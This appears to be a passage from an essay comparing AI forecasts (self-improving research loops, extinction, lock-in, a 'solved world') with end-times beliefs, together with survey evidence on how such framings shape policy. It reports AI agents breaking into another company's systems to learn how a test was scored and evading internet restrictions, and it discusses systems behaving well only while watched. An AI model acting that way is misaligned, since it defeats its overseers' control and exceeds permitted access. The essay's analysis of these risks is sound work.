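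Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points comes to 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated, so the true figure may be lower still. They also think the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out that the loop will sustain itself soon.

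The calculation is fragile because there was almost no direct evidence for the second number, and the first rests on an estimate from 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing faster than the calculation assumes, but algorithms are improving no faster, then each unit of research produces less progress and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

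### Spurts and bottlenecks

A loop that sustains itself this year can stop next year. Suppose that training a model involves two jobs that cost $50 million each, and that AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Further savings on that job are now worth almost nothing, and progress stalls until AI also gets better at the other one. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

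Other obstacles are physical. Eth and Davidson (2025) consider two in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Researchers may need ever more computing power to discover better algorithms, and each new system takes time to train. A company with better AI earns more and can buy more chips, which can ease the first obstacle. This second loop, through the economy, is slower than the first loop and can meet local opposition. In the United States, such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

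AI may also get better at only some things. It improves most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and tuning algorithms. Progress there could keep accelerating while AI remained mediocre at work that takes years to judge. Mathematicians would then see a sudden change that might be hard to notice in a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

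### The evidence of 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures about its own research. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In September the company added an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is hard to trust by itself. The company had found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. Later in September, Naam (2026) made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

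The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in November an outside group, METR, found Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and it attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People still ran the research and mostly used AI as an assistant.

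METR could see models that Anthropic had not released, which explains part of the difference. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

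Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted the criticism. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining the speed-up would give other developers a road map. The measurement may also exaggerate the real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check. If the earlier period was unusually slow, later progress would look fast by comparison.

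Anthropic also had a commercial reason to appear to be advancing quickly. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the company was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. KSL reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but that they give it access to and free use of their models.

*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes another objection, that Anthropic's progress comes from spending on chips, which has grown even faster. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models. This answers part of the objection, but companies also need chips for experiments and for running their AI assistants.

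Even if METR's doubling is real, it doesn't establish whether the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which a system can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification. For example, a laboratory that doubled its staff would speed up once and then continue at the new pace. That single jump would look much the same as one caused by the first cycle of a self-improvement loop.

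Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that the doubling understates AI's contribution. AI speeds up research work, but progress also depends on chips and data, and research has diminishing returns. If progress rose with the square root of research work, for example, doubling progress would take four times as much work. The argument is sound, but it also helps the sceptics, because steeper diminishing returns mean that each new generation of AI has to contribute more to keep the acceleration going.

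In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best unreleased model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. If that figure were accurate, the loop would be close to Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

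Forecasters disagree about what follows. In a joint paper published in September 2026, more than twenty researchers, including the modern AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, noted that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. The blogger thezvi goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a "naive extrapolation" puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but no obstacle to the population curve was visible in 1960 either, and METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

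### Slow diffusion

A sudden change inside a few companies may not be sudden for everyone else. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own pace, and they expect adoption to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The benefits came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers so that each machine could have its own motor. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill, and for good reason. They describe a program for predicting sepsis that performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

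"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. It defends a version of the transition view in which society has time to adjust. A survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite supports this view. Of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

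*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply, argued that people were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. More importantly, it argued, an AI company that automates its own research can use a new model as soon as it works, without first having to persuade a hospital to adopt it or rebuild a factory.

METR's findings support the reply on the second point but are not relevant to the first. The two sides are also closer than their titles suggest. In a joint article later in 2025, members of both groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology only until it became strongly general. They still disagreed about how soon that might happen, if at all.

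Slow diffusion protects jobs and institutions from a sudden shock, because they change only as customers adopt the technology. It offers less protection against a machine that is already dangerous before it is sold.

### The extinction argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe such a machine in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has six premises:

1. Developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers or write goals into them.
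2. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks makes it pursue goals persistently and find ways round obstacles.
3. Those goals will differ from the ones its developers intended. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, and humans invented contraception.
4. Hardly any such goal is best achieved by keeping people alive. People use energy and matter that the machine could put to other uses, and they might build a rival.
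5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. Nobody can predict its moves, just as a beginner can't predict how a chess program will win, but the beginner can predict who will.
6. Developers get only one attempt. They can practise on systems too weak to kill everyone, but their methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough.

So if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone dies.

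The extinction predicted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has two of the five features of an eschatological expectation, finality and totality. It lacks salvation and judgement, as any extinction by an indifferent machine would. Yudkowsky and Soares are vague about imminence because they think the outcome is much easier to predict than the date. The extinction is not inevitable, since it depends on someone building the machine, and they want governments to prevent that. Unlike an apocalyptic preacher, who tells people to prepare for the end, they tell people how to prevent it. Their claim about the cause can also be examined one premise at a time.

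Many critics attack the third premise. Developers, unlike evolution, test their systems in thousands of situations and retrain those that misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that tests only show how a system behaves, and that a clever system could behave well while it was being watched. The hacking incidents of 2026 are some evidence for their view. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test, apparently to find out how the test was scored, which nobody had wanted them to do. But people did find out, and the agents were far too weak to resist being stopped, so the incident also shows that developers still get practice in catching and stopping systems that misbehave.

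Suddenness matters to finality in the sixth premise. Soon after the book appeared, William MacAskill objected that if AI improves gradually, developers can learn from each system before they build a slightly stronger one. This objection weakens the argument considerably but doesn't refute it. Even if progress is gradual, there is a first system that could take over if it tried, and the lessons from weaker systems may not apply to it. A fast feedback loop would also leave developers less time to learn those lessons.

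The confidence of the conclusion is harder to defend than any single premise. If each of the six premises were 90 per cent likely and independent of the others, the probability that all six are true would be about 53 per cent. Yudkowsky has long objected to this kind of multiplication, because the truth of one premise can make the next more likely and because an outcome can come about in several ways. Both points are fair and raise the figure, but hardly to near certainty. Even a 5 per cent risk would still be a very good reason to be careful.

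### Coxon's resignation

Few people who fear extinction hold the argument in its strict form. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans, he gave up company shares he had not yet earned. His willingness to lose money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it gives outsiders weaker evidence that he was right, since people have also given away their possessions before the dates of failed prophecies.

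The replies are more informative because they came from people with different views about how AI would develop. Paul Christiano had long expected a gradual takeoff that people could make safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He added that "most people could die" and announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit to reduce the danger.

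Christiano warns of an outcome that is imminent and, because he calls it "irreversible", final. But he describes it as a risk, and one that would affect "most people" rather than everyone. He probably would not have taken the job if he thought the outcome was fixed. Evan Hubinger also describes a near-term risk, which he puts at above 10 per cent this decade.

The case also separates suddenness from finality, two ideas that usually appear together. For years, slow takeoff was the reassuring position, but Christiano's statement suggests that a gradual change can still be irreversible.

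His change of mind is weak evidence for outsiders, who can't see what he saw, but it counts for more than a warning from someone who had expected extinction for twenty years.

### Lock-in

People might survive and still lose the ability to change their future. Rulers have often claimed that their rule would be permanent. The Nazis, for example, promised a thousand-year empire that lasted twelve years. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask why such claims have always failed and whether artificial general intelligence would remove the causes.

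Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AI could make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, though they do not predict that this will happen. Institutions can change or lose power when rulers grow old and their successors have other ideas, when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, when officials reinterpret the founder's doctrine until it means something else, or when rival states win wars or grow richer. They argue that AI could deal with all of these threats.

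The first requirement is a record that never changes. Manuscripts decay and scribes make mistakes, but a computer can keep many copies of a digital file, compare them and correct any that disagree with the majority. For example, each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) might have one chance in a thousand of flipping each year.

| Number of copies | Chance per year that the majority is wrong about a bit |
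|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | About 1 in 330,000 |
| 5 | About 1 in 100 million |
| 21 | About 1 in 3 × 10²⁷ |

A billion-bit file kept in 21 copies and checked every year would have less than one chance in a trillion of containing even one error after a million years. This estimate holds only if the copies fail independently. Keeping 21 copies is no safer than keeping one if a single person can alter them all at once.

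Judges can change a constitution's meaning without changing its text, so a perfect record of the rules would not be enough. The proposed solution is for the regime to also store an AI system that understood the original intention, or a digital emulation of the founder's brain, and start a fresh copy for each new case. The copy would have no memory of the intervening centuries, so its understanding of the rules would not have drifted.

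The regime would also need enforcers. A human dictator depends on thousands of people who might desert him, whereas AI systems that fully shared the regime's goals would have no reason to. They could watch everyone, replace workers who went on strike, and check one another for signs of change. Copies in different places would let the system survive an earthquake or a fire.

Several things could still break the regime. A flaw in the original enforcer would exist in every copy, and error correction would preserve it. A rival of similar strength could fight the regime, which is why Finnveden and his co-authors assume an institution whose power nobody can challenge. An alien civilisation might arrive. The founders could also leave a way to amend the rules, and a later generation might use it to abolish the rules altogether.

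The largest uncertainty is whether anyone could build AI enforcers that reliably pursue the regime's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody now knows how. If they are right, superintelligent enforcers would kill the would-be dictator who used them along with everyone else, though the machines might then lock in goals of their own. If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong, extinction is less likely and permanent tyranny is more practical. Progress on controlling AI therefore reduces the risk of extinction but makes permanent tyranny easier, unless people also settle who controls the AI.

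Lock-in isn't necessarily evil, since a permanent guarantee against slavery would also qualify. But even well-meaning founders would make their mistakes permanent along with everything else. Someone who had locked in the best moral opinion of 1700, for example, would have preserved slavery.

Judged by the five features, lock-in is final or nearly final, and it is total if the regime rules the world. Finnveden and his co-authors do not call it inevitable or promise that it will save anyone. It still challenges the transition view of people such as MacAskill and Moorhouse, because history would continue only in an odd sense if nobody could alter the most important facts.

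### A solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what would be left to do if everything went well. He imagines a "solved world" at technological maturity, where people have nearly every ability that physics allows and also govern themselves wisely. He uses this world as a thought experiment and does not predict that it will come about.

Bostrom thinks the familiar worry that machines would take people's jobs is the shallow part of the problem, because people without jobs could still exercise, study or bring up children. In a solved world, many of these activities would lose their practical point too. A pill would keep the body fit, and runners would know that running achieved nothing more. A machine could put knowledge of Greek straight into the brain, and a robot might be better at calming a baby than its parents are.

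He offers several replies. People could feel more pleasure, and for longer, than anyone does now. They could have richer experiences, such as of beauty, and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole without carrying it there. Other people could also give them purposes that no machine can fulfill on their behalf. If a son promises his dying mother that he will look after her garden himself, he can't keep that promise by having a robot do it.

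The last reply is the best because it describes purposes that people would not have to invent. It also implies that the world is not completely solved, because people who still make promises can break them. They can also still compete for one another's love and attention, which no technology can make abundant for everyone at once.

Bostrom's solved world would bring something like salvation and change every part of life, but he gives no date for it and does not call it inevitable. It also may not be final, even though technology would stop improving because there would be nothing left to invent. The inhabitants might still quarrel, grow bored as Bernard Williams expected, or decide to live without some of their machines.

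### How each ending could be undone

"Final" means something different for each of these outcomes, and the differences appear when one asks what could reverse them.

| Outcome | Who is left | Why it lasts | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No people | Nobody remains to act | Nothing |
| Lock-in | People or machines under fixed rules | Enforcers prevent change | A shared flaw, a stronger rival or an amendment |
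| Solved world | People with few practical problems | People have little reason to change it | Their own decision, or a failure of government |

Extinction is permanent without further effort from anyone. Lock-in has to be continually enforced, and a single failure could end it, so calling it permanent is a prediction about how well the enforcers will work. A solved world lasts only while the people in it prefer it. In Christian eschatology, God guarantees that the new order will not fail. None of the three AI outcomes has such a guarantor, and even a locked-in regime that claimed to be one would depend on its engineers.

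Extinction contradicts the transition view outright. Under lock-in, civilisation continues, but nobody can fix any problem that the founders failed to notice. In a solved world, civilisation continues with most of its problems gone. Neither a steady doubling of the economy nor even a self-sustaining loop in AI research leads to any of these three outcomes unless something else also happens: a machine escapes control, a group takes power and keeps it, or people manage to govern very great abilities wisely.

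## What each framing does to belief and policy

What people expect from very powerful machines may affect how wisely they govern them. Critics of eschatological language claim it makes people passive, fanatical, deferential to an elite or blind to the harm AI does now. Critics of the transition view claim it makes people complacent about catastrophe. These claims are about the effects of belief, so their truth does not depend on whether the forecasts come true.

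| Claimed effect | Proposed mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Passivity | Nobody can alter a fixed ending or benefit from saving for a future that won't arrive | Surveys on climate change and other threats, all correlational |
| Fanaticism | When everything is at stake and time is short, ordinary limits seem petty | Surveys of apocalyptic belief in the United States, also correlational |
| Deference | A godlike machine, or the experts who build it, must know best | Mostly conjecture |
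| Blindness to present harms | Attention is limited, and the larger danger uses it up | Randomised experiments |
| Complacency | Humanity survived farming and industry, so it will survive this | Mostly conjecture |

### End-times belief and climate policy

Most of the evidence on passivity comes from research on Christians and climate change. *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance* (Barker and Bearce, 2013) argues that people who expect the world to end have less reason to accept costs now for benefits later. According to HuffPost's *Do Beliefs In The 'Second Coming' Hold Back Climate Change Action?*, Barker and Bearce used a 2007 American survey in which 56 per cent of respondents believed that Jesus would return. Believers were over 12 per cent less likely to agree strongly that the government should curb global warming, even after controlling for ideology,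 views of the Bible, demographics and climate scepticism.

This is a correlation, and something else that believers have in common could explain it. Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* also criticizes the question, which asked respondents whether global warming required "immediate government action" to prevent catastrophic loss of life. People could disagree because they distrusted the government, for example, or because they disliked the word "catastrophic". The article's author had run nine focus groups with conservative Christians. In every group, participants thought scientists were predicting an apocalypse and objected that only the Bible foretells how the world will end.

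The focus groups did include some apathetic people, mostly in a small-town Pentecostal church whose members thought the last days had begun. One called money spent on research a waste. Most other participants expected Jesus to return at some unknown date, and they still kept bank accounts and sent their children to college. In ASU News' *Climate change, the apocalypse and skepticism* (2020), the environmental scholar Veldman says that feeling embattled with secular culture shaped evangelicals' attitudes more than end-time beliefs did.

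Later surveys point the same way. Pew Research Center's *How Religion Intersects With Americans' Views on the Environment* reports that people who think humanity is living in the end times are somewhat less likely to see climate change as a serious problem. In *Association of Religious End Time Beliefs with Attitudes toward Climate Change*, Lowe, Jacobson and colleagues (2023) asked 1,520 Christian students at 35 American colleges more detailed questions. Nearly nine in ten believed that Christ could return at any time, but this belief was not significantly related to their views on climate.

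Whether students expected God to destroy the earth or renew it mattered slightly more. Those who strongly expected him to destroy it were more than twice as likely as those who strongly expected him to renew it to call global warming a low priority rather than a high one. But students who strongly expected him to destroy it and gave global warming a low priority made up less than 3 per cent of the sample. Political ideology predicted the answers much better. The students were young and unusually religious, so the percentages may not hold for other Americans.

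### Who people think will cause the end

For *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues surveyed 1,409 American adults about the end of the world, including secular endings. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Nearly a third of respondents expected the world to end within their lifetime. The survey asked how soon the end would come, whether humans would cause it, whether a god or other supernatural force would, how much influence the respondent had over it, and whether it would be good or bad.

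Each respondent then read about one kind of global risk. The technological risks included unregulated AI, according to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026). People who thought the end of the world was near, or that humans would cause it, judged the risks to be more severe. Those who expected it soon also supported more extreme action against the risks, while those who attributed it to a divine force supported less extreme action. These patterns remained after Billet and his colleagues controlled for conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

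The results contradict the claim that anyone who expects the end gives up. They also seem to conflict with Billet's remark in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. His survey found that people who blamed humans for the end took the threats more seriously. Perhaps dread has both effects, on different people or at different strengths, but a single survey can't establish that.

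People who welcomed the end of the world were more tolerant of the risks but also supported more drastic action against them. The researchers called this puzzling. Billet told the broadcaster DW that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can bear threats that distress others. That may explain why they tolerate the risks, but it doesn't explain why they support drastic action.

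If AI follows the same pattern, people who think careless developers would cause extinction would probably demand action, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. People who think a law of technology has already fixed the outcome would probably behave more like those who leave the end to God. The second prediction is conjecture, because Billet and his colleagues asked about supernatural forces, not laws of technology.

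### Extreme measures

Neiheisel and Djupe (2026) argue in *Why is JD Vance Talking about the End Times?* that apocalyptic belief is dangerous. They wrote after Vance, the American vice president, said he "wouldn't be shocked" to be living in the end time. In their surveys, 33 per cent of respondents in 2021 and 29 per cent in 2023 agreed that the world was entering the prophesied End Times. They report that such beliefs are associated with anti-democratic attitudes, gun hoarding and extreme reactions to diversity in believers' communities.

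Their short article summarises earlier work without giving the size of these effects. It is also uncertain what causes what, since someone who already feels threatened may both buy guns and take an interest in prophecy. About three in ten people share this belief, so it can't by itself make people dangerous.

Billet's measure of "extreme action" included martial law and spending a massive part of the national budget on the threat. Support for martial law is worrying, but heavy spending might be sensible if the threat were real. A survey that combines the two can't distinguish fanatics from people responding reasonably to a serious danger. None of this research looks separately at people who expect a singularity, so the claim that their belief makes them fanatical remains untested.

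### Deference to machines and their makers

Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, predicts that people will obey a superintelligence much as believers obey a god. He starts with the pocket calculator, whose multiplication nobody checks, even on a one-dollar model from an unknown maker. He then imagines a superintelligence that has ended one world war and prevented a dozen others. If it named a hundred people to be killed for the good of future generations, he suggests, many people might accept the decision because of its record. He calls this kind of government a "technocratic theocracy".

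Uyar offers no survey or experiment, and the comparison with the calculator is weak. People trust calculators because anyone can check a sum on paper and errors are soon noticed. Nobody could check in the same way whether a killing would benefit people not yet born.

Belief in superintelligence is common. In a study by the media researcher Michael Latzer, reported by the Swiss broadcaster SRF, 45 per cent of Swiss internet users said they believed in a future superintelligence, and a quarter of regular ChatGPT users expected the technology to help people overtake biological evolution. Latzer warns that such ideas can stop people from thinking rationally about technology, but the 45 per cent figure does not show that this has happened. "Believing in" a superintelligence can mean trusting it or only expecting it to exist, and in the second sense Yudkowsky, who expects it to kill everyone, is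 also a believer.

People may also defer to the developers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading researchers and company heads signed it. According to Fisher and Severini, UN secretary-general António Guterres responded within two weeks by proposing steps towards global governance of AI. He said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat, but experts were in fact deeply divided.

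Fisher and Severini argue that politicians defer too much to AI developers, because knowing how today's AI works isn't enough to predict how technology will develop over decades. They want historians, philosophers and political theorists to take part. Their point about expertise is fair, but Guterres hardly deferred to the developers when he responded to their warning by proposing to regulate what they build.

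### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, quotes this editorial and a similar *Washington Post* article in which critics complained of an obsession with one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of others.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first and third experiments used only Americans, and the second used half Americans and half Britons. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read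 none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If doomsday stories distract people, readers of the existential headlines should have worried less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

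| Rating after reading about existential risk, compared with the control group | Experiment | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | Third | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 |

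The headlines clearly made people take existential risk more seriously. Only the drop of 0.42 supports the distraction charge, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, where the small rise was well within chance. A rough calculation from that experiment's published figures suggests that a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

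These experiments are the best evidence on any of the claimed effects, because random assignment rules out the explanation that different kinds of people read different stories. But participants saw a few headlines once and answered immediately afterwards. They could also rate every danger highly, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose its subject. Existential risk might therefore still crowd out other subjects in parliaments and newsrooms. Hoes worded the result carefully, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

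Talk of extinction may have the opposite weakness and leave most people unmoved. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has failed to mobilise the public for long, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry most about immediate harms. But concern about jobs might lead to employment laws that would do little to prevent extinction.

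### Complacency

People who compare AI with steam power may prepare for unemployment but overlook the risk of extinction. They can easily assume that humanity will survive this revolution because it survived two earlier ones. Billet's survey offers slight support for this worry, since people who thought the end of the world was further off saw global threats as less severe.

Barker and Bearce's reasoning, however, implies that someone who expects civilisation to last has more reason to pay for its safety than someone who expects it to end soon. Writers who hold the transition view also draw different lessons from the past. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a past century compressed into a decade to argue for urgent preparation, while Altman uses the long history of progress to reassure his readers.

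Hoes and Gilardi varied which outcomes people read about, so their results can't separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the forecast. A better test would give two randomly assigned groups the same forecast, with the same probabilities, but describe it to one group as a new industrial revolution and to the other as the end of the human era. Both groups would then say how much they wanted governments to spend on prevention.

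### Inevitability as a political claim

If superintelligence is inevitable, governments have little left to decide except who should build it first. Fisher and Severini trace how belief in its inevitability spread from Vinge and Kurzweil to the heads of AI companies.

An obvious objection to Kurzweil was that every technology's progress follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then flattening. Kurzweil replied that whenever one technology flattens, another takes over with a steeper curve, so the overall trend stays exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used, thinks the overall trend is itself the middle of an S-curve. The two shapes look much the same until growth slows, so past data can't easily settle the dispute. S-curve forecasts can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis expected the share of people using the internet to level off at about 72 per cent,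 but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

Later writers often kept Kurzweil's conclusion but dropped his story about the universe. In 2021 Altman called the future "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, distances himself from the singularity movement in *The Coming Wave* (2023) but still treats exponential growth as certain. He attributes this growth sometimes to costs and incentives and sometimes to technology itself.

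Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is more cautious than Kurzweil and replaces his trend with surveys of experts, which suggested that human-level AI was likely by the middle of the century. But Fisher and Severini note that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences organised by the people who ran the surveys. Experts who thought general AI was not worth discussing were probably less likely to attend or to answer. Belief in the singularity may therefore have influenced data that seemed to be independent evidence for it.

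This history can't disprove the belief that general AI is inevitable. Fisher and Severini's more important claim is that the belief can be self-fulfilling. If general AI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Two companies each decide whether to race or to wait until the technology is safer. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one company.

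| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 8 | 0 |
| Company races | 6 | 3 |

Suppose two companies must each choose whether to race or wait, and p is the probability that the rival races. Waiting is worth 8(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 6(1 − p) + 3p, so waiting is better only when p is below 40 per cent. A company that thinks its rival will probably race should therefore race too. If both think so, both will be right, and each will get 3 instead of the 8 they would have got by both waiting. Persuading them that the race is not inevitable would be enough to stop it if it brought each company's estimate of p below 40 per cent.

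That conclusion depends on the payoff of 6 for racing against a rival that waits. If the payoff were 10, each company would do better by racing, whatever it expected the other to do. Changing their beliefs would then achieve nothing, and only an enforceable agreement would stop the race. Fisher and Severini's argument works for companies that would rather wait together than win alone. Vinge assumed instead that the prize was too large for anyone to hold back.

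### The interests of the sellers

People who sell AI have an obvious reason to call it godlike. In an essay on the religious ideas of technology leaders, the writer Sam Kahn doubts that Elon Musk's prediction that "money won't matter in 2036" is an economic forecast. Musk sells cars, space travel and AI, and customers who think money will soon be worthless may spend it more freely. Kahn compares him to a preacher who tells his congregation that the millennium is coming and then asks for their money. In *The Washington Post* in August 2026, Geoff Shullenberger made a similar charge about talk of superintelligence. SRF adds that anyone who can claim to be building something as powerful as God will easily find investors.

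The charge is plausible, and it is a good reason to discount what company heads say about their own products. But it doesn't apply to everyone who makes such claims. Another of Kahn's examples is a 2003 philosophy paper in which Bostrom, who had no such product to sell, considered whether people live in a computer simulation.

Critics also use commercial motives to explain warnings of disaster. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who suspects that company heads issue these warnings because regulation would protect them from new competitors. If promises of paradise and warnings of doom both count as sales talk, critics could make the charge about almost anything a company says. Commercial motives are more useful to consider when a statement would cost the speaker money. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google the month the extinction statement appeared and attributes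 his pessimism partly to being "mildly depressed".

### Choosing the pace

Some of the same company heads now treat the speed of AI development as a choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* also treats the pace as something people can decide.

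The companies have stopped some of their work, too. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused much of the work on its most capable models after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October.

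These decisions contradict the strongest form of the inevitability claim, that competition makes any restraint impossible. They are weaker evidence that anyone could stop the technology altogether. The August pauses were short and came after security incidents. Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to the evaluators, who need not slow its work. It made the steps that would slow its work depend on agreement with others. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has implied that the industry doesn't need to slow down. METR later estimated that Anthropic had been making progress at about twice its earlier pace.

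In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned against thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way and called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. In his view, some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 sounded like preachers and demanded drastic measures on too little evidence, which provoked a backlash.

This is Amodei's impression rather than a measurement, but research on climate change gives it some support. Religion Dispatches notes that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that people who received dire warnings became more doubtful about global warming and less willing to do anything about it. But Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk made readers take that risk more seriously. If there was a backlash against warnings about AI, it may owe more to politics and lobbying than to readers' immediate reactions.
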